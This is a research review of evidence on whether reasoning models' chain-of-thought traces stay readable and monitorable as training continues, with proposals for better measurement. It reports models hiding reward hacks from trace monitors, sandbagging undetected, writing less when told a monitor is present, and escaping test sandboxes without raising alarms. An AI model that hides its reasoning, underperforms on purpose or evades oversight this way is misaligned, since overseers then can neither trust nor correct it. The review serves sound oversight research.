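Monitorability rose early in the two runs and then changed little. OpenAI had worried that length limits, random drift, or a model learning to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards might reduce monitorability, but none of these lowered the score materially. OpenAI calls the runs only two data points and does not rule out a decline at much larger scales. Its later GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

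OpenAI found that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer. If traces grew in the first part of these runs, the added length may explain most of the early rise in the score, with wording contributing little. Comparing checkpoints at equal trace lengths would separate the effect of length from that of wording.

A monitor's score could also stay flat while traces become less clear, if they become more complete at the same time. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor can fail because the trace lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it. A monitor can also fill in gaps, as in the paper's example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this can still follow the working. The flat score is therefore evidence only against an extreme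 decline in readability, because a monitor could hardly have kept its score if most of the text had turned into gibberish.

### A late decline that was noise

One evaluation, which tested whether a monitor could detect sandbagging, appeared to show monitorability falling late in a frontier run. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to how the original analysis chose which problems to score.

The evaluation samples each problem 30 times with a prompt change meant to induce sandbagging and 30 times without it, and estimates the effect as the difference between the two error rates. If the change has no effect and the model gets a problem wrong half the time either way, the two rates will still usually differ by chance. The changed prompt will seem to increase errors on a little under half of such problems, by about 11 percentage points on average.

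The original analysis kept every problem with an apparent increase. As training went on, the average effect fell towards zero, and more of the problems kept were ones where the increase was due to chance. The monitor found no sign of sandbagging in these problems because there was none, but the analysis counted them as missed detections. When the researchers read samples from late in the run, they found that many wrong answers were ordinary mistakes.

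To correct for this, OpenAI uses 18 of the 30 samples from each condition to decide whether the effect on a problem is large enough to be credible, and the other 12 to calculate the score. A lucky fluctuation in the first group then can't inflate the effect measured in the second. OpenAI also doesn't report a result when fewer than 10% of the problems qualify. By that rule, the sandbagging results are unreliable from about step 600 onwards.

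The correction removes the evidence of a decline but doesn't show stability, because the series now stops at about step 600. This problem is likely to be common in long runs. A test that relies on catching bad behaviour runs out of data once training makes that behaviour rare, and data from the end of a run is what forecasts of longer training need most. OpenAI points out that tests on ordinary tasks, where the model isn't misbehaving, would still work, though nobody knows how well they predict failures in real use. Readability can still be measured when bad behaviour is rare, because every trace can be scored.

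OpenAI's step counts also can't be compared with R1-Zero's, because neither the original announcement nor the correction gives batch sizes and trace lengths.

### Larger models at equal capability

The same OpenAI study examined model size more carefully than comparisons of finished models can. The researchers trained a family of increasingly deep and wide models whose pretraining computation spanned a hundredfold range, then gave each one reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. Testing each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which set how long it thinks, let them compare models of different sizes that were equally capable.

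In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra cost of running the smaller model for longer a monitorability tax. Larger models may be harder to monitor because they do more computation per token, so they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

If that explanation is right, the larger models' traces may have been just as clearly worded but less complete. The study doesn't separate unclear wording from missing reasoning. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one fell far from the trend, so the relationship with size may be less regular than two orders of magnitude of data would suggest. The study also varied pretraining, so it doesn't show what happens when a model of fixed size gets more reinforcement learning.

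### Training that could see the trace

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model and in which training put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. By the end, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) had increased by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking had become 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks with no mention in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

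In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. This fits OpenAI's finding that monitorability holds up when training doesn't act on the trace. It also shows how important it is to keep training and the trace separate, which OpenAI aims to do but has sometimes accidentally failed to do. The comparison is a very narrow measure of wording, though, because a model that stops writing "hack" has left something out, but its remaining sentences may be as easy to read as before.

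### Control over the trace

Several laboratories now also measure CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change its reasoning trace when instructed to. A model that can do this might be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

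Frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised scores slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell with longer reasoning and with more training after pretraining. The evidence from within a training run comes from an open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, whose score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

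In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which OpenAI published in November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase controllability. They also found that models reason better without a trace when their base model predicts text better, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. They see these findings together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, though they call both measures imperfect proxies.

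The OLMo result and the November finding are compatible, partly because a compliance score can fall while a model's control improves. Suppose a model follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences, and a single slip counts as failure. It will complete a 50-sentence trace without a slip about 61% of the time. If training halves the slip rate to 0.5% but lengthens the trace to 500 sentences, the model will succeed only about 8% of the time. Runs that greatly lengthen traces could therefore lower the score, while runs that keep them short raise it. Some instructions, such as to include a given phrase once, don't get harder with length in this way.

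The content of the training probably matters more. A reward for correct mathematics does nothing to preserve any ability a model had to follow instructions about its trace. Training on a broader range of tasks may reward close attention to instructions, and that habit could carry over to the trace. METR (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on only about 240 examples each of reasoning that followed instructions about its form. Average controllability rose from 2.9% to 8.8% on OpenAI's tasks, which differed from the ones used for fine-tuning. Model-generated data could have a similar effect if it includes traces in which an earlier model followed such instructions.

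Differences between developers also suggest that the training recipe matters. According to Cheng, Gemini models, even the weaker ones, generally have more control over their traces than OpenAI's models do.

A rise or fall in a model's control over how it writes its traces doesn't show whether they are getting harder to read. A model that can't switch to lowercase on request may habitually write either plain English or private shorthand. Greater control might even improve readability, since a developer could tell the model to write more clearly, but it would also make the trace less trustworthy as evidence of what the model is doing.

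### Which results concern readability

Only two rows in the table concern wording, and both come from o3. Neither has a published rate of unreadable text.

| Run | Dose range | Quantity measured | Direction | Readability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, capability training | Early to late checkpoints, without step counts | Statements that the model may be in an alignment evaluation | Up from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests | No |
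| o3, capability training | Same checkpoints | Use of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" | More frequent, and more often about outside oversight | Partly (word meanings) |
| o3, late checkpoint to release | Includes safety training | Repetitive nonsense | Up, by one researcher's reading | Yes |
| Two OpenAI frontier runs | Beyond step 600 in at least one evaluation | Monitorability (g-mean²) | Early rise, then little change | No |
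| OpenAI model family | Hundredfold range of pretraining computation | Monitorability at equal capability | Generally lower in larger models | No |
| Google, small run with pressure on the trace | Start and end | Reward hacks that the trace doesn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% | No |
| Google, comparable run without visible thoughts | Whole run | Mentions of hacking | Roughly constant | No |
| OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math (open model) | Whole run | Controllability | Down by more than a factor of ten | No |
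| OpenAI's November 2026 study | Pretraining to reinforcement learning | Controllability | Can rise with reinforcement learning and model-generated data | No |

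## What hidden and summarized traces keep outsiders from measuring

Outside researchers can't fill these gaps by testing the leading models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't show customers the raw traces. Outsiders have to rely on summaries, a few excerpts, the system cards that developers publish with new models, tests by organizations with special access, and the models' answers.

### What developers show, and why

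All three companies return the trace as an encrypted block that the customer can't read, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, the security company Snyk's account of research led by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. Customers usually get a short summary as well. By contrast, anyone who runs a model with public weights, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's open Qwen models or OpenAI's GPT-OSS, can read every token, which is why so much of the research on readability uses these models.

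Developers hide traces mainly to prevent distillation, in which another developer trains a model on a stronger model's output. In February 2026 Anthropic accused several competitors, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, counts distillation from reasoning traces among the most urgent kinds. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who got the company's models to reproduce hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption on it.

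OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, treats distillation as a safety issue as well as a commercial one, because a copied model may have dangerous skills, particularly in hacking, without the original's safeguards. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes the experiment behind OpenAI's case, in which student models trained on coding and defensive security work did better when they learned from exact traces than from high-level summaries. This is a good reason to withhold the exact text, but it doesn't justify withholding statistics about the text, since nobody can train a student model on a readability score.

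O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them, because the trace often shows the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong.

For a time, outsiders could recover some hidden traces. The researchers Snyk worked with passed an encrypted block from a strong model to a weaker one whose safeguards they had defeated, and the weaker model repeated the reasoning word for word. These traces could in principle have supported a readability study, if the researchers had checked that the weaker model wasn't tidying or garbling the text. OpenAI has since made extraction much harder. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

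Hiding traces may also change how they develop. DeepSeek worked to make R1's traces readable because it expected users to read them. A company whose customers see only summaries has less commercial reason to do this. But it also has less reason to train its traces to look presentable, and such training could make them a worse record of what the model is doing.

### What a summary removes

A summarizer is a model that rewrites the trace for the customer, so the customer sees the summarizer's wording instead of the wording a readability study would need to score. In the earlier pen example, the correct trace in plain English and the correct trace that reads "q15 v3 > 5k, k4 up > 20 fin" could both produce the same summary: "The model worked out that 15 pens make five packs and cost $20."

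Suppose that 2% of a model's traces are unreadable early in training and 20% are by the end. If the summarizer always writes fluent English, the summaries will be fully readable at both points, and outsiders who see only the summaries will miss the decline. Conversely, if the developer switched to a summarizer with a clipped style, the traces would seem to have become less readable even though they had not changed.

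Counting foreign words in the summaries doesn't show how many were in the traces, because the summarizer may translate them. Changes in word meaning are even harder to detect. If a trace refers to "watchers", the summarizer might copy the word, replace it with "graders" or leave the sentence out, and the customer couldn't tell which had happened.

Because a summarizer has to read the trace, it could flag every passage it couldn't follow, and the developer could publish how often that happened. A missing summary is less informative because it can have several causes. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The traces might have been too long, too sensitive or too garbled to summarize, or the service might have failed.

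### Excerpts chosen by evaluators

Evaluators sometimes see raw traces and publish parts of them, as METR did after testing GPT-5. These excerpts are among the few places where outsiders can read a closed model's raw reasoning, but they are selected and may not be representative.

Published excerpts may exaggerate how strange the traces are. Evaluators looking for deception or awareness of being tested will publish striking passages, and readers share the oddest of those. Excerpts could also understate the strangeness. Each has to make a point that readers can follow, so evaluators may leave out pages of muddled reasoning that illustrate nothing, and the developer may influence what is published.

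In both cases, the excerpts are good evidence that a kind of text occurs but almost no evidence of how often. If an evaluator reads 1,000 traces and publishes the five strangest, the excerpts could look much the same whether five traces were strange or 500. Even a small random sample avoids this problem. If 20 randomly chosen traces are all readable, the true share of unreadable ones is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence. If 300 are all readable, the limit falls to 1%.

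METR has also begun to test monitoring more systematically. Its *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) aims to measure how well a monitor model detects problems such as cheating. These scores don't depend on anyone's choice of passages, but they measure detection rather than readability.

### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

A few figures in system cards come closer to measuring the wording of traces. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that is about 55 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and one or two for the other models.

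An increase of more than thirtyfold is unlikely to be noise, but it is less alarming than it sounds. Apollo found that the foreign words often matched the surrounding English sentence in meaning, so a bilingual reader could probably follow many of them. They were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Loops can inflate the count, since repeating one Chinese word a thousand times adds a thousand tokens.

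The average also doesn't show how the foreign words are distributed across traces. If all traces were the same length, a share of 0.55% could mean a few foreign words in every trace, or one trace in about 180 written entirely in Chinese. The measure would also miss o3's "disclaim disclaim illusions", because those words are English.

The number of non-Latin tokens doesn't rise steadily across the three models. The GPT-5.2 version had slightly fewer than GPT-5, and the jump came with a model trained for coding. More reinforcement learning could have caused the jump, but so could different data, a different starting model or the removal of an earlier constraint on language.

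### Monitorability and legibility in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline in monitorability from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor scored lower for most output lengths even when it had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning, according to the passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Shorter outputs therefore can't fully explain the decline.

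Much of the decline seems to come from what Astra leaves out. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When the prompt said that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to hide anything, the monitor caught far fewer. Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no written reasoning.

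A readability score can leave out empty traces entirely. If 40 of 100 attacks have no trace and the other 60 have clear ones, every trace that exists is readable. A study would need to report empty traces separately.

In another test, OpenAI asked the models to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When the hidden task was mathematics that the model needed to work through in writing, a monitor that saw both trace and actions always detected it.

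The card does include a direct judgement of readability, from tests AISI ran before the release. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and that phrases with unclear meaning had become more frequent, though AISI could still generally understand the raw reasoning. This is the most direct published evidence about wording in a frontier model of late 2026, and it points towards a modest decline in readability between releases.

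OpenAI gives no rate for the unclear phrases, so they could have increased from one per hundred traces to two, or by much more. AISI also expected some of them to make sense to a reader with the right context, such as the categories in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules. An OpenAI employee and an outsider might score the same trace differently, so researchers who publish a measure should state which kind of reader they assume.

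The AISI analysis covered only single-turn tasks. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of multi-step tasks. If that holds up, the single-turn result understates the legibility problem in multi-step tasks, which people increasingly use such models for.

### The AI Security Institute's December report

On December 2, 2026, AISI published a broader study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It draws on tests of frontier models before their release and concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. The technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技) reports the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

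| Property | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | At most about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Leaving specified content out of the trace when told to | Less able | More able, but still rarely over tens of thousands of words |
| Attempts to escape the weakest test sandbox that succeed without raising an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (an unnamed developer's model) |

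The change in how much mathematics the models can do without writing out their reasoning is large, though uncertain. In the September card, AISI estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The change also affects how much of a model's reasoning appears in its trace more than how readable the trace is.

The sandbox result has even less to do with wording, because the monitor in that test was given only the model's actions, not its trace. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a version with its safeguards turned off.

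AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they think they are being watched. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If models' writing also changes when they suspect a test, traces from test sets may be clearer or vaguer than those from ordinary use.

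The weakening properties for which 凤凰网科技 gives figures don't include readability, and the study's abstract doesn't name the properties. This doesn't mean AISI found readability stable, as its September assessment of Astra pointed the other way. The published numbers that show monitorability declining in December measure unwritten reasoning, control and evasion, not how clearly models write.

### Visible answers

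Anyone can collect closed models' answers, which have also become harder to read. For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) gathered conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and counted constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or harder reading. These include strings of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and verbs such as "bite" or "swallow" with subjects that aren't alive. The researchers also counted pairs of adjacent words that never occur in a reference collection of human text.

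All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word combinations than people did, and more verbs with unsuitable subjects. To check that topic alone didn't explain this, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves its meaning but replaces its wording. Most of the difficult constructions became less common. Machine translation tends to make any text more conventional, but the Llama models' text changed much less, so translation alone doesn't explain the drop.

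In the open Olmo family, rare word combinations increased from the base model to the instruction-following model to the reasoning model, which hints at an effect of training. But these versions differ in several kinds of training, so the increase can't be attributed to outcome rewards alone. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a penalty on length. The model learned to choose shorter constructions even where people wouldn't, and it did the same with constructions that weren't in that training.

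The hidden traces may not have deteriorated in the same way as the visible answers, because developers train answers to please readers and mostly try to leave the trace alone. Claude Opus 5.5's visible text scored better than Opus 5's on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult constructions, but Anthropic could have achieved that by training the answers, with no effect on the trace.

Researchers could test how well answers serve as a proxy for traces by running the same counts on both in open reasoning models, including Olmo. If the counts for traces and answers rose and fell together across many checkpoints, answers from closed models would be more useful evidence about their traces. The counts would need some adjustment, because software that parses English sentences handles equations and clipped notes badly.

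### The least a developer could publish

A developer could provide most of the missing information by publishing one small table per training run. To produce it, the developer would sample traces on a fixed set of harmless questions at the start of reinforcement learning, at the end, and at three or more points in between. Five checkpoints would take 11,500 traces, at the 2,300 per checkpoint calculated earlier.

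The table would need only three of the details listed earlier for any reported trend: the share of unreadable traces at each checkpoint, the amount of training so far, and the timing of any reward, filter or fine-tuning that acted on the trace. If the amount of training is secret, a percentage of the final amount would do. The table should also give the median trace length and the shares of traces that are empty, stuck in a loop or partly in another language.

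The developer should also publish the judge's instructions and its scores on traces from an open model such as GPT-OSS. Outsiders could then read those traces to see what a given score means and whether they agree with it. If the developer reported training amounts as percentages of the final total, outsiders could see whether readability fell steadily or levelled off during the run, but they couldn't compare companies.

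None of this would give a competitor text to train on. Some of this reporting already exists. Guan and colleagues said in April that OpenAI would report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, and they added results to the cards of several older ones. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the European Union's code of practice also has developers report monitorability to the EU's AI Office, the kind of reporting Korbak and colleagues had called for. Those filings would help outside researchers only if the figures became public.

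Readers would still have to trust the developer's choice of questions and judge. An outside tester could remove much of that doubt by choosing the questions, drawing the sample and scoring it on the developer's own computers, then taking away only the totals. AISI has already read Astra's raw reasoning before a release. For this test, it would also need access to earlier checkpoints from the same run.

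## What else could produce the trend

Even a table of readability scores from every checkpoint wouldn't show that longer outcome training caused a change in them. Traces can become harder or easier to read during a run for other reasons, and anyone judging a claimed trend should check for at least these:

| Other possible cause | Known example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned its style before the run | DeepSeek started R1 on rewritten traces from R1-Zero | Score step 0 and ask which models wrote the starting data |
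| The questions or the length limit changed | R1-Zero's responses jumped in length when DeepSeek doubled the limit | Continue a second copy of the run under the old settings |
| Short traces earned more | GPT-OSS-120B's combined legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 in 200 steps with a length penalty | Repeat the run without the penalty |
| A grader could see the trace | Google's small run, where the model stopped mentioning many of its reward hacks | Change only the trace and see whether the reward moves |
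| The study reported only its best checkpoints | The early monitorability gains that Xiong and colleagues found | Score every checkpoint, or fix the choice in advance |
| The host or sampling settings differed | R1's illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28 on another host | Run every checkpoint on one system, at two temperatures |
| The judge writes in the same odd style | Qwen models reading traces from other seeds of the same recipe | Compare the judge with people and with unrelated models |

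### Style inherited from earlier models

Developers often mid-train a model on traces from earlier models before reinforcement learning, so odd wording may predate the reinforcement learning run. Suppose reinforcement learning raises one model's share of unreadable traces from 1% to 10%. The developer then mid-trains the next model on those traces, and its share rises only from 9% to 10% during reinforcement learning. A tester with only the two finished models might count two cases of drift, although nearly all of the increase happened in the first run.

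Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones. 1a3orn suspects that the GPT-5 models picked up their style from o3's traces. If so, the strange vocabulary they share with o3 counts as only one piece of evidence about outcome training.

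Scoring the traces from step 0 catches a habit that is already common, but it would miss one that appears in one trace in a million and spreads only once training rewards it. The developer should therefore also search the starting data for the strange words that appear in later traces.

### Training questions that favour a style

A change of questions can bend a readability curve even if the reward rule stays the same. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. They study traits that the reward doesn't target but that become more or less common because they happen to go with success or failure:

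change in average trait = covariance of weight and trait + average of (weight × change in the trait's score)

The weight is a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before it. The last term is zero if the same text always gets the same score. This no longer holds if a laboratory changes its judge partway through.

Suppose a fifth of a model's traces are in shorthand, and that these reach the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. An update that makes each correct trace 4.8% more likely and each wrong one 5.2% less likely raises the share of shorthand from 20% to 20.16%. Hundreds of such updates would raise it substantially. If shorthand traces were less accurate than the rest on the next set of questions, the same reward would make shorthand rarer.

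Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied the share of correct hints from 10% to 90% and ran a control without hints. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half of the time followed almost every wrong hint in a fixed test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. Following hints is a simpler trait than readable writing, but the experiment shows that training data can teach a habit that the reward doesn't score.

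A length limit can also favor terse traces. Under a limit of 4,096 tokens, a clear solution of 5,000 tokens earns no reward, while a terse one of 3,500 earns full reward. Raising the limit to fit the longer solution might therefore improve readability, regardless of the number of training steps. Training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the old limit and one with the new, would separate the effect of the limit from that of further training.

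### Very small length penalties

GRPO can magnify a tiny length penalty just as it magnifies a small difference in a language reward. Suppose four attempts at a question are all correct, but two take 20 tokens and two take 12, and the reward falls by 0.001 per token. The longer attempts then get an advantage of −1 and the shorter ones get +1. That gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in the pen-price example.

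The effect is again much weaker when some of the attempts are wrong. But as a model masters its training questions, more groups of attempts will be entirely correct, and length will determine more of the updates. The traces could then become clipped late in a run even if the penalty never changed, so a small penalty doesn't rule out this explanation.

### Chosen checkpoints, temperature and familiar judges

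Reporting only the most readable of several checkpoints can inflate a gain. If readability scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten checkpoints will score on average about 1.5 points above the true level. Choosing the most accurate checkpoint instead avoids this error, but that checkpoint may come from a different point in each run, which hides differences in the amount of training.

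Sampling settings can distort the apparent trend in readability even when they stay fixed. Outcome training tends to concentrate probability on fewer continuations, so at the same temperature a late checkpoint will pick unlikely words less often than an early one does. Later traces may therefore look cleaner even while the model's learned writing habits become stranger.

A model judge may rate strange text as readable because it writes that way itself. In Sullivan and Koller's Qwen experiments, traces from reinforcement learning had a clear advantage only when the readers were Qwen models trained the same way from different random seeds. A laboratory that used its previous model as the judge could get inflated readability scores for the same reason.

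### Graders that saw the trace by accident

Programs can't check the results of some tasks, so developers have a language model read a record of each attempt and score it. If that record includes the trace, reasoning that looks innocent or is well written may score higher, and the training no longer rewards outcomes alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported runs in which this happened.

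Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the trace to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error went unnoticed in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood also reports that Anthropic exposed the traces of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

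The larger error occurred only in computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic could compare traces from those tasks with traces from unaffected ones, such as software engineering. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so Anthropic would need to make the same comparison in a model trained without the error.

Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. The chance of finding at least one exposed trace is above 99.9% if the error rate is 8%, but only about 1% if the rate is 0.01%. A program could catch rarer errors by altering only the trace in a large sample of attempts and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that setting up a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

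The same article praised OpenAI for apparently not using its models' reasoning traces to compute rewards. OpenAI later disclosed that some of its graders had seen the traces too. It found this by building a system to detect such training and applying it to past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw the traces scored 1.5% of the attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the error probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Seeing the trace made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability unaffected, but didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

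Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says the evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. It still worries about effects too small for these tests to detect. Two graders without access to the trace might give different scores 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, so OpenAI could miss a grader whose score depended on the trace 1% of the time.

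A weak effect could still matter in a very long run. Redwood's rough guess is that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have used ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them, that would be 150 billion tokens, about 70% of the 211 billion that R1-Zero could have produced in its whole run. If the trace changed the score in 1% of those attempts, the model would have trained on 1.5 billion tokens under direct pressure on its reasoning.

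OpenAI also ran experiments to test how much grading it takes to change a trace. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the trace sounds, but points out that rarer properties may respond differently. It estimates about a 3% chance that the training taught the models to stop mentioning something concerning, such as a wish for power. Such a change might not affect monitorability or readability scores, because the remaining text would be as clear as before.

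The small run in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of what pressure on the trace can do. In the figures Cheng quotes, unmentioned reward hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of the total. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as signs of hacking did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were roughly 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. Words associated with hacking declined much more than mentioned hacks did, so the model may also have become less blunt when it did mention a hack.

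Training in this run acted on the thoughts themselves, so the run is not evidence about outcome-only training. Disclosure declined as training continued, and someone who didn't know about the pressure on the thoughts could easily attribute the decline to the number of training steps. The comparable run without visible thoughts does bear on outcome-only training, and mentions of hacking held steady in that run. The contrast supports Google's explanation, although one pair of runs can't show how much two such runs would differ by chance.

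Training may change the trace even when the grader can't see it. A model that learns to make its answers look harmless may start to write harmless-looking traces too. Those traces also make a harmless-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer can reinforce them. Redwood Research thinks that this spillover, or the habit of training new models on old ones' outputs, could easily matter more than OpenAI's accident. Spillover is less likely when the grader is a program that only compares a number with the correct one, because it doesn't reward any particular tone.

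### Whether drift is the default

These accidents have intensified a dispute about what readable traces show. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who reads raw traces from frontier models, argues that outcome training causes semantic drift unless developers act against it. ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) reported in August that Schoen sees nothing pushing the language of a trace towards standard English. Schoen estimates that words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" are close to their ordinary meaning about a third of the time and otherwise too vague to interpret. "Craft" seems to have come to mean assembling the answer that the user will see, as in "let's craft message to final".

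Schoen expects the result to resemble private notes on a phone rather than an entirely new language, and thinks drift is avoidable because easy countermeasures would probably work. But on this view, clear traces after long training are a reason to suspect pressure on the trace. Schoen thinks all of Anthropic's models have in effect had such pressure, through exposed traces, spillover or traces inherited from earlier models.

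nostalgebraist and 1a3orn give more weight to where training starts. nostalgebraist finds the traces of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other model families much closer to ordinary English than o3's, although some of these models are more capable and probably had more reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist thinks readability depends on details of the training setup, and that a good starting point may be enough to keep a run readable. 1a3orn thinks mid-training largely determines the style, and regards o3's repetitive nonsense as a fault that better training would remove. 1a3orn accepts that words like "watchers" may take on slightly specialized meanings, but doesn't consider that a new language.

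Each side can explain almost any finished model, because the model's traces could result from a good or bad starting point as easily as from undisclosed pressure or drift. The released o3 doesn't fit either account neatly. Its safety training included fine-tuning on traces, yet that training seems to have made the repetition worse.

If Schoen is right, a model that starts with clear traces and has no pressure on them will use words with changed meanings as training continues. If nostalgebraist and 1a3orn are right, most such runs should stay readable, and runs that begin with odd traces should stay odder. Both views predict clear writing when the traces start clear and are also under pressure, so Claude's readable traces can't show which view is right.

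To settle what causes the trend, we would need a long run whose developer had scored the traces for readability at step 0 and confirmed that no reward depended on their wording. The closest example is the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained without a language reward, which started with readable traces and still drifted away from the intended language. That supports Schoen's view on language mixing, but it isn't evidence about word meanings. OpenAI found changes in word use during o3's capability training, but it hasn't published how readable o3's traces were at the start.

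Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring how much different training pressures contribute to a trait's spread. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework might show whether a new use of a word such as "scoreboard" spread because it helped produce correct answers, shortened the traces or suited a grader's preferences.

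### A design that separates the causes

A study could test both sides of the dispute and control for the main confounds by training one model in four ways:

| Condition | Starting traces | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Clear | Right-or-wrong reward | Shows whether drift occurs without pressure on the trace |
| Odd start | A tenth in shorthand or mixed languages | Right-or-wrong reward | Shows how much the starting data matters |
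| Visible trace | Clear | As in the main condition, but a grader also sees and scores the trace in 8% of episodes | Shows whether accidental grading could keep traces clear |
| Fine-tuned control | Clear | Imitation of the starting model's own correct traces | Shows what further training does without reinforcement learning |

None of the conditions would use a length penalty, a language reward or a KL penalty, and the questions and length limit would stay fixed. The control should train on the model's own traces because human solutions might make its writing clearer and exaggerate any decline in the other conditions.

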